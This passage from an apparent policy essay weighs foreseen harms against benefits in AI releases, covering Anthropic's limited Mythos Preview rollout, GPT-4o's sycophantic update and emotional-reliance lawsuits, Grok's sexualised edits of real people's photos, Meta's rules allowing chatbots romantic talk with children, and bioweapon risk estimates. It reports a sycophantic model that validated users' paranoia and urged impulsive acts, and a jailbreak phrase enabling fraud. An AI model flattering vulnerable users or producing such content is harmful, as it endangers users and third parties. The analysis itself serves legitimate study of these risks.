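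There is good evidence that developers learn from releasing models. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its forecasts for GPT-5.6 depended on real conversations with earlier models. Testers cannot reproduce the variety of requests that a large public makes, even if they invent strange ones.

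The argument works best for harms that are frequent and individually small. The hundreds of harassment violations that OpenAI could expect from GPT-5.6 are enough to measure the problem and train a better filter. But if a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack each year, the developer would probably see no attacks for decades, and the first would be a catastrophe. Even after ten years without an attack, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about a quarter.

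Releases also have to actually be gradual. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in ability than most of its earlier releases, so selling it to everyone in April would not have been a small step. And a developer must be able to act on what it learns from a release, which is much harder once it has published the model's weights.

The argument about society adapting often supports a limited release. Glasswing gave software companies time to adapt before the public had a comparable model. Developers can also sometimes learn in safer ways. In April, Anthropic planned to try its new cyber safeguards on an Opus model first, because an attacker who got past them would gain less from it than from Mythos Preview.

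### Does learning from harm make the harm a means?

If a developer releases a model to learn from what goes wrong, the harm starts to look like a means of learning, which the doctrine of double effect does not permit.

The developer can reply that it learns from people's use of the model and does not need anyone to get hurt. If a million people use the model for a year and nobody comes to harm, the developer has learned that its safeguards work, which is what it most hoped to find out. It can also learn a great deal from attacks that its filters stop. The terror bomber, in contrast, needs to harm civilians, so his plan fails if they have all fled.

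This reply is convincing for most releases, but it depends on how the developer responds when something goes wrong. Suppose a company discovers in the first week that a certain phrase gets its model to help with fraud. If it fixes the flaw that afternoon, it has learned from the fraud without needing it to happen. But if it leaves the flaw open for a month to collect examples for its next filter, it is relying on the fraud to continue and using the new victims' losses as a means to improve its product.

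Quinn's question, whether someone deliberately involves the victims for his own purposes, is harder to answer. A developer that studies its customers' conversations involves them in something like an experiment. If the model gives one of them dangerous medical advice, Quinn might count her as a victim of direct agency, so the developer would need a stronger justification than for a side effect. Informed consent might provide one, but customers don't give it by accepting terms of service that hardly anyone reads. If a hacker uses the model to empty a stranger's bank account, her loss is a side effect because the developer was not studying her and had no use for her, but she had not agreed to anything.

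A developer should count what it learns from releasing a model as a benefit only if it could not have learned the same thing more safely, even when the harm is only a side effect. Paid testers can find many jailbreaks before launch, but they cannot easily discover how a lonely person's behaviour changes over six months of talking to a chatbot. The case for learning from real use is therefore much stronger for the second kind of question, provided the developer watches closely and acts on what it sees.

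### What holding back costs

The most obvious drawback of holding a model back is that people have to wait for its benefits. Mythos Preview was dangerous because of its hacking skills, but it was also better than earlier models at science, programming and office work. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5. If a million people would each have saved an hour a week by using it, they lost nine million hours in total. Protecting hospitals from attack may justify that loss, but the people affected rarely know about it.

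However, wider access would not always have helped. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they could not verify, report and patch them as fast as the model found them. More searchers at that point would mostly have added to the backlog. Half-finished repairs are also dangerous, because once a flaw is public, attackers can target anyone who has not installed the fix. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

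Limited access also favours those the developer chooses. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and a small bank that competes with it might reasonably feel aggrieved. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access. Anthropic reasonably argued that an attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, so repairing their software protects many who never use the model. But it also thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and by early June it had chosen about 200 organisations.

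Governments can make the choice to limit access even more divisive. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order against foreign nationals applied even to those who worked at Anthropic.

A developer gains the most when it limits a model to a few users. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the software flaws it found. There is no sign that it considered this, but for several weeks a private company knew how to break into much of the world's software, and everyone else had to trust it not to.

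A head start may also be shorter than the developer expects. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

Finally, fewer researchers, journalists and customers look for faults in a model that the public cannot use, so nearly all the evidence about an internal model comes from its developer. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review. Anthropic admits in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it later found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought the errors were not very dangerous in a model of this ability, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

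Anthropic published those admissions, and a full system card, for a model that it was not selling to the public. Developers do not always find out quickly what their internal models are doing. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face a week after it happened. By the time METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August report, in October and November, the company's staff had been relying on Model 2 for at least two months. If a model is powerful enough to attack another company from inside a test, outsiders should examine it before the developer's staff start to depend on it, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

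## What happened when harm to users was foreseen and the product was released?

Developers have held models back mostly because of the risk of hacking and weapons. They have been quicker to release products that might harm people emotionally or sexually, even after someone had described the danger. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 until August 2025.

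### A warning about attachment

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024, three months after launching the text version of the model. The company reported that some early testers talked to GPT-4o as though they had a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks looked harmless but wanted to find out what would happen over longer periods.

OpenAI thought a human-like voice might lead people to trust the model too much. People who enjoyed its company might also need other people less, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. OpenAI expected that a model that remembered personal details would create "a compelling product experience" but might also make people dependent on it. It said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

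Concern about emotional reliance could not have stopped GPT-4o's release under OpenAI's safety framework at the time, because the framework had no rating or threshold for it. The framework covered cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and OpenAI could not release a model rated high in any of them. GPT-4o was rated borderline medium for persuasion and low for the rest.

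The passage shows that OpenAI foresaw that some users would become attached to the model, but it did not estimate how many. Tian Xueyuan likewise warned of a harm from China's one-child policy without estimating its size. The passage is mainly about the new voice features and does not mention suicide or delusions. OpenAI published it after the text launch, so it doesn't show how much the managers who approved that launch knew.

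Gambling seems the closest fit of de Zwart's four reasons for permitting a foreseen harm (the others are choosing the lesser evil, indifference and moral weighing). OpenAI mentioned a possible benefit alongside the possible harm, which is a start on weighing them, but it promised research instead of setting a limit that the model had to meet. Judging by what OpenAI had published, this was a fairly small gamble, and a few affectionate remarks from testers would not have justified keeping GPT-4o from everybody.

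The gamble became harder to defend as the months passed, because OpenAI kept updating the model without testing for the harm it had named.

### The update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

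The cause was probably a change in training. OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them on several signals, and adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score well. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal weakened the effect of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

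An invented example shows how this can happen. A man tells ChatGPT that his colleagues are plotting against him. One possible reply gently questions this and another agrees with him:

| | Main signal | User feedback | Score if feedback counts for 10% | Score if feedback counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions him** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| **Agrees with him** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

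A model can learn to encourage paranoia without anyone intending it. At some point between the two weightings, the agreeable reply starts to score higher than the alternative, and training then makes replies like it more common.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that the update was sycophantic. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, as we would expect if it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about safety. Their comments made OpenAI consider holding the update back, but it launched the update because the users' reactions were positive.

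By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI later wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI also wrote that it "didn't catch this before launch", which is only partly right. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added this work to its pre-release tests. It knew about the type of harm and had a vague sign of trouble in this version, but did not know how bad this version was. The episode therefore falls somewhere between a permitted outcome and an accident.

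OpenAI's decision to release the update looks like a gamble too. It was hardly the lesser evil, since users would have lost very little by keeping the old version for another two weeks. Indifference doesn't explain the decision well either, because OpenAI reversed the update within days.

The release meets most of the conditions of double effect, but OpenAI's reason for going ahead was weak. Updating a chatbot is acceptable in itself. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, which its published guidelines discouraged, and its plan did not depend on one. It rewarded replies that people liked, and would have been content if people had liked honest ones. But OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it did not plan to announce it. When a product will be only slightly better, even a vague warning from experienced testers is enough to justify another week of testing. Walzer demands that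 people accept some burden to reduce a harm they foresee, and here that burden would have been very small.

OpenAI deserves credit for explaining this publicly, even though doing so gave its critics more material. Outsiders know about the testers' doubts mainly because the company disclosed them. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression.

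### A million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as percentages, which The Decoder converted into people on the assumption that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
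|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Adding the rows together gives nearly three million, but that total counts some people more than once because they appear in more than one row.

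Each number is uncertain even on its own. OpenAI pointed out that when a condition is rare, a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800,000 users, or 0.1%, were planning suicide, and that OpenAI's system detected 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged 6 in every 10,000 of the other users, it would add about 480,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. Two-fifths of the people flagged would then not have been planning suicide. The true number could also be higher than the estimate if the system missed many people who expressed themselves indirectly.

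More fundamentally, these figures do not show how much distress ChatGPT caused. Any group of hundreds of millions of people includes many who are suicidal, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it because it is free, private and available at any hour. A crisis hotline would have a far higher percentage of suicidal users than ChatGPT, but that would not be evidence that hotlines make people suicidal.

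To find out whether ChatGPT harmed its users, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it, or with a different version. The April update made such a comparison possible. For a few days OpenAI gave people a more sycophantic model they had not asked for, then withdrew it. If signs of delusion or dependence rose in those days and fell afterwards, that would be evidence that the model's behaviour mattered. A few days may be too short to show much, since the lawsuits describe harm that built up over months. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check.

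The figure for attachment is a little different from the other two, because a person can be suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT but can't be attached to ChatGPT without using it. Even so, the attachment may not be causing harm. OpenAI tried to count only cases in which someone seemed attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But someone who stopped seeing friends before ever using ChatGPT might look the same in the data as someone who stopped because of it.

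The October estimates show that OpenAI now knows that very large numbers of vulnerable people use its product. It cannot treat these people as unforeseeable exceptions when it designs the next model. OpenAI could less easily have cited such a figure in 2024, so the estimates are not proof of what it knew when it released GPT-4o.

### Did the safeguards improve?

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Clinicians compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations and judged that the new one gave fewer undesirable answers:

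| Type of conversation | Fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o | Answers the clinicians judged |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 39% | 677 |

The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are rough. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It separately estimated that the October update reduced undesirable replies in real conversations by 65% to 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5.

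This is the best evidence of a benefit to users in distress. ChatGPT may help a person with suicidal thoughts by replying calmly and giving a helpline number when no other product is there to do so. OpenAI says the model can give people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professional help. It has not published figures on how many people took that advice, or on how they were doing a month later. Producing replies that clinicians approve of is a reasonable goal, but their approval does not show that users feel better.

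The improvement also makes the earlier releases somewhat harder to justify. If more than 170 clinicians could help OpenAI halve the bad answers about suicide, then some of GPT-4o's bad answers were preventable. OpenAI could have consulted psychiatrists in 2024, even if the techniques did not yet exist. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, fourteen months after promising to study it.

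OpenAI announced other changes in September 2025, after the first lawsuit over a suicide. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said it was starting to send conversations showing acute distress to models that reason before answering, because they follow safety guidelines more consistently. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts.

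Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of the users who complained surely missed a product that had helped them, but others may have become dependent on it, a risk OpenAI had warned about a year before. Both groups would have made much the same complaints, so a developer cannot treat such complaints as straightforward evidence that a model benefits its users.

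### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. As Fortune (2025) reported, they alleged that the company's systems had detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but had not ended them, because OpenAI put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of rushing a dangerous model to market to win the AI race.

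OpenAI replied in November that Raine's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuit quoted selected excerpts from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, The Decoder reported, so the public cannot check either side's account against them.

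Both sides' accounts of the transcripts could be true. A hundred suggestions to seek help would be reassuring if ChatGPT made one at every dangerous moment, but much less so if it gave harmful replies in between. Raine's history is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but it does little to show that OpenAI could not have foreseen a user like him, since many teenagers have suicidal thoughts.

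The Raine case concerns how the ordinary versions of GPT-4o behaved. People sometimes connect it to the sycophantic update, but Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released that update.

More lawsuits followed, and in February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) combined twelve California cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, while Raine's father opposed it. In their petition, the plaintiffs who sought the combination blamed features such as ChatGPT's memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. OpenAI had itself linked memory and human-like behaviour to reliance in the system card. That helps the plaintiffs show that the company foresaw a risk, but it does not show that the features caused any particular death.

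The combined cases have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs. In a separate federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing it in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both decisions were procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

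State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen new complaints in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

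At present, the claims about GPT-4o stand roughly like this:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI thought some users might come to rely on GPT-4o emotionally | Established by its system card |
| It launched the April 2025 update despite some testers' doubts | Established by its own account |
| It had no test for sycophancy before that launch | Established by its own account |
| ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times | OpenAI's claim, with the transcripts under seal |
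| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market to beat its competitors | Alleged |
| It designed ChatGPT to make people dependent | Alleged |
| ChatGPT caused or contributed to deaths | Alleged, and OpenAI denies it in Raine's case |

The allegation about dependence matters most for double effect because, if true, it would make users' attachment a means of keeping them subscribed. OpenAI's public documents treat reliance as a fault, which is evidence against the allegation. But OpenAI also considers how people use a new version when deciding whether to launch it, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

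Internal records could resolve this, for instance by showing whether managers rejected a less warm version of GPT-4o because people spent less time with it. The lawyers may eventually obtain such records, but a settlement could keep them private.

One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, ChatGPT had drawn him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI will help cure cancer, but says, "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old."

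This is a good argument about proportionality because it requires the benefit to come from the same use that carries the risk. OpenAI could answer that teenagers benefit from using ChatGPT for schoolwork. That supports offering them a product that helps with algebra and ends a months-long conversation about whether life is worth living, but it does not obviously support giving a 15-year-old the same companion as an adult.

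### Grok and pictures of real people

In the next case, the people harmed were often not users. In late December 2025, xAI, which then owned the social network X, made it easy for people on X to have its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs that others had posted. Many asked Grok to put women in bikinis or see-through clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, sometimes directly under the woman's own photograph.

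It was easy to predict that xAI's video generator would produce fake sexual videos of real people, because fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread across X itself in January 2024 and reached tens of millions of views. When xAI launched the generator with a "spicy" setting in August 2025, a journalist at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Swift without any request for nudity. xAI's rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but no filter blocked these videos. Consumer groups asked regulators to investigate that month.

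The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women and covered nine days. Neither estimate measures the number of victims. The Center did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes invented people and may include people who had asked Grok to edit their own photographs.

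X first said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9 it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month.

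The users who made these images were to blame, as X said, but X could have stopped thousands of them with one restriction, and it took about three weeks to announce one. That restriction also makes the launch harder to defend, because people can remove a stranger from a holiday photograph just as well when the tool is blocked from undressing anyone. Allowing the harmful images therefore added almost no benefit. The release fails on proportionality and on Walzer's demand, whatever xAI intended.

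Indifference fits best of de Zwart's reasons, because the warnings were public and specific and the most obvious safeguard was missing. A gamble is also possible, since somebody at xAI may have thought the existing rules and filters would be enough. Without the company's test results and messages from December, outsiders cannot tell whether staff raised the danger and managers overruled them, or nobody checked.

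It is also unclear whether the sexual images were partly a means of promoting Grok. xAI had advertised its willingness to produce racier material than its competitors, and public edits brought Grok a lot of attention. That does not show that xAI wanted pictures of women who had not consented. But if its records showed that managers delayed the restriction because the trend was attracting users, those managers would have been using the women to promote the product.

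### Meta's rules for talking to children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One rule allowed the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, though the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

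Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had reviewed the document, and the examples did not concern an obscure technical point, although a few bad ones could have slipped through in more than 200 pages.

Members of Meta's safety teams had also objected to chatbots built for romantic and sexual role-play, partly because minors might use them. Their objections appear in internal messages that New Mexico filed in court in January 2026 as part of a child safety lawsuit. Meta replied that the state had picked out messages to give a misleading picture. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters that month.

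This case differs from GPT-4o because Meta had written the behaviour into its rules. GPT-4o flattered people against OpenAI's guidelines, whereas a Meta chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could have been following its instructions. The harm to the child might still be a side effect, since Meta had no need for the child to suffer. But double effect first requires the act itself to be acceptable, and it is hard to see how authorising a product to flirt with children could be. If that is right, no amount of benefit would have justified the authorisation.

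The published rules and messages do not show why Meta allowed it. The reviewers may never have pictured a real child reading the replies, which would be closer to thoughtlessness than to indifference, or they may have done so and decided that stricter rules would make the chatbots dull. The messages among the people who approved the rule would be more informative than the rule, particularly if one of them had asked why a chatbot needed to be romantic with a child and got no answer.

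## How can foreseen harm be weighed against benefit?

Letting a chatbot flirt with children may be wrong however much good the chatbot does elsewhere. Most releases are different, because selling a general-purpose model is acceptable in itself. Whether a developer can justify such a release depends largely on proportionality, which requires comparing the harm with the benefit.

### Probability times size

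In its February Risk Report, Anthropic defines "expected damages" as the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up over all the harms:

expected harm = Σ *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

Comparing expected losses with expected gains works well for harms that happen often. The hypothetical voice-copying company forecast 500 frauds, with a plausible range of 100 to 5,000. If a typical victim loses $4,000, the expected loss is $2 million, with a range of $400,000 to $20 million. If patients and publishers gain $50 million from the product, the gains exceed the losses across the whole range, so the company doesn't need a precise forecast to make the comparison.

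Catastrophes are harder to weigh against benefits. An insurer can plan around averages because it sells thousands of policies, and the good and bad years even out. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 deaths on average, but the actual toll will be either zero or a million.

The probability of harm is also usually a guess. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives their overall ratings in words, not numbers. In a footnote to the February edition, the company says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally.

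Weighing harm against benefit informally may be more honest than using a made-up number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI labs can use a "10%" chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

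A company that releases a model is assuming some probability of harm, whether or not it states one. One way to make that assumption explicit is to calculate how likely the harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit. In August Anthropic observed that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If we take that as $200 billion, the event would cost $20 trillion. A release that brings $10 billion in benefits is then worth the risk only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an event. For a catastrophe ten times as bad, the limit is 1 in 20,000. The developer may not know the true chance, but it can say whether its evidence shows that the chance is below the limit, and a reviewer can disagree.

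Historical evidence on the limit is hard to use. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that the Bush administration's fear of terrorists with such weapons helped lead the United States into the Iraq War. The terrorists of that period only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. Overestimating a harm can evidently also cause great harm. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that today's discussions of unconventional weapons have become "fantastical".

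*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. These assessments often assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. The paper challenges this assumption with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

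Which side is right depends on why past attacks were rare. If few people wanted to make such weapons, the record is still a good guide to future risk, but if many wanted to and could not, a model that makes the work easier removes the reason attacks were rare. Anthropic's rule for choosing which threats to study seems sensible here. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.

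### An estimate for a new biological weapon

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August estimate for new biological weapons rests on three guesses about each group: the chance of a serious attempt (1% to 10%), the chance of success (1% to 10%) and the chance of use per decade (5% to 20%). Multiplying them gives *q*, the chance that one group causes a catastrophe. If *n* similar groups act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

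The middle column below uses about 3.2%, 3.2% and 10%:

| Groups | All three guesses low | Middle | All three guesses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5.5 |

Anthropic's overall range matches the row for ten groups. The number of groups therefore matters about as much as any of the three probabilities, and a better model could increase that number. Mowshowitz accepts that a catastrophe is unlikely as long as only a small number of groups have the necessary resources, but he thinks it would no longer be so unlikely if the requirements fell much.

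The three steps also affect one another, because people are more likely to attempt what they expect to succeed at. If AI doubled the chance of success, and that doubled the number of attempts, the middle estimate for ten groups would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250. Mowshowitz similarly says he would expect far more attempts from groups that could often succeed.

He also notices that, by Anthropic's account, attempts are probably under way. The company's February report cited "credible evidence" that secret weapons programmes exist. If one of the ten groups is certain to try, the middle figures for the other two steps give that group alone about a 1 in 300 chance of causing the catastrophe, three times the earlier figure for all ten combined.

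The decision to release a model depends on how much the model adds to the total risk, and none of the above gives a developer that number. Suppose the chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000 per decade without the new model and 1 in 900 with it. Then the release adds 1 in 9,000. If the chance were already 1 in 50 and the model helped nobody cause the harm, the release would add nothing. Mowshowitz would put the risk above 1 in 50 per decade even in a world without AI, so on his view much of the danger does not come from Claude.

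Anthropic does consider added risk elsewhere. In February it concluded that if sabotage by AI models made some other catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to turn test results into estimates of the harm from attackers who work alone. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

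Those figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, at a cost of roughly $8 million per death. Readers can dispute either number. The weak point for a developer is the "if" assumption, because the developer would have to show how many extra graduates its own model enables with its safeguards on. The estimate falls significantly when safeguards work and rises when AI helps people discover new viruses.

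A test that measures only speed would not be enough. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift, or improvement in what people can do with AI's help. Mowshowitz is not very worried by uplift of that size, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries more about people who could not have done the work without a model. A biologist who finishes in seven months instead of ten was already dangerous without the model, unlike a failed chemistry student.

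### What may count as a benefit?

A model can help a pharmacist check a drug interaction in ten minutes instead of an hour, or help a patient get the right dose. These are the least controversial benefits of a release, and developers have some evidence of them. Anthropic reported in February that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature over 28 days. It has also described how the biology software company Benchling uses Claude to help researchers structure their data, and how Biomni uses it to speed up the analysis of biological data.

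But the number of users does not measure how much they gained. Some of those scientists may have saved a week of work, and others may have tried the tool once and gone back to their usual search engine.

At one point, the February report uses the gains to scientists as a reason for not adding a safeguard. Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help someone design a new weapon. It feared that doing so could seriously hold back beneficial research, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. This concern is fair, because people can also die when a filter delays a vaccine. But Anthropic gave no figure for how much research the wider filters would hold back or how much risk they would avoid, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision was.

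By the time of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's tests seemed to show considerably more uplift. Mowshowitz says the company responded with "draconian" filters on everything biological. If so, it accepted a larger burden on scientists as the danger grew, as proportionality requires.

Another kind of benefit comes from the developer's position, since a company with one of the best models can do safety research and governments listen to it. Anthropic's February cost-benefit determination rests on benefits like these. The company says staying at the frontier lets it inform the public about AI, make safeguards cheap enough for others to copy, and put extra effort into valuable uses, for example by offering nonprofits a 70% to 75% discount.

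There is a good case for counting indirect benefits, because leaving out a large benefit only because it is indirect would be arbitrary, particularly when we count indirect harms such as misuse. A university laboratory can invent a filter, but it cannot easily show that the filter works for millions of paying customers without driving them away. Anthropic also thinks that working with widely used models gives its advice credibility "beyond what we would have (and deserve) otherwise". It supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, which passed. If work of this kind makes everyone's models a little safer, it could be worth more than all the hours that Claude's users save.

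The company is judging its own importance, and the benefit can't be measured because nobody knows what would have happened without Anthropic. Another company might have developed similar filters a few months later, and SB 53 might have passed anyway. By August the list of benefits had grown to include Project Glasswing and Anthropic's refusal to cross its "red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz summarises the argument as "You should see the other guy". He thinks several of the claims have some merit but fall far short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic.

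A company can also easily count this benefit more than once. Suppose its safety research prevents $5 billion in harm a year, and it makes six releases that year, each adding $2 billion in expected harm. Each release looks worthwhile when compared with the full $5 billion, but together they add $12 billion in expected harm. A company that justifies its releases by its position needs to add up the harm from all of them. Anthropic's Risk Reports do at least cover all its models together.

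Anthropic's position at the frontier may also do harm by speeding up its rivals. Anthropic discusses this risk in one part of the February report and the benefits of being at the frontier in the next. Both come from the same success, so a fair estimate would subtract the harm from the benefits.

The company wrote that its section on benefits "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise". A larger risk does need a larger benefit to justify it, but this means that the most dangerous releases would be justified by the evidence outsiders can check least. Before using this argument for a risky release, a developer should get an estimate of the benefits from somebody with no stake in the release's success.

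### Has anyone measured both sides?

Very little research from 2025 and 2026 measures the harms and benefits of AI releases together. *Dual Use AI Capabilities* estimates deaths, but its headline figures are not accompanied by an estimate of lives saved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only misuse that the company disrupted, so the total harm cannot be calculated from it.

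A Belfer Center report on AI and biotechnology calls the civilian benefits promising and the security risk severe. It looks for rules that would reduce catastrophic risk without slowing legitimate medical research. This framing is useful for policy, but "promising" and "severe" are too imprecise to show whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

Nobody seems to have published a study that estimates the benefits and harms of a single release in the same units. Cybersecurity probably comes closest, because people can count both flaws and attacks. Project Glasswing's partners counted more than ten thousand serious flaws, but to measure the benefit we would need to know how many attacks the repairs prevented.

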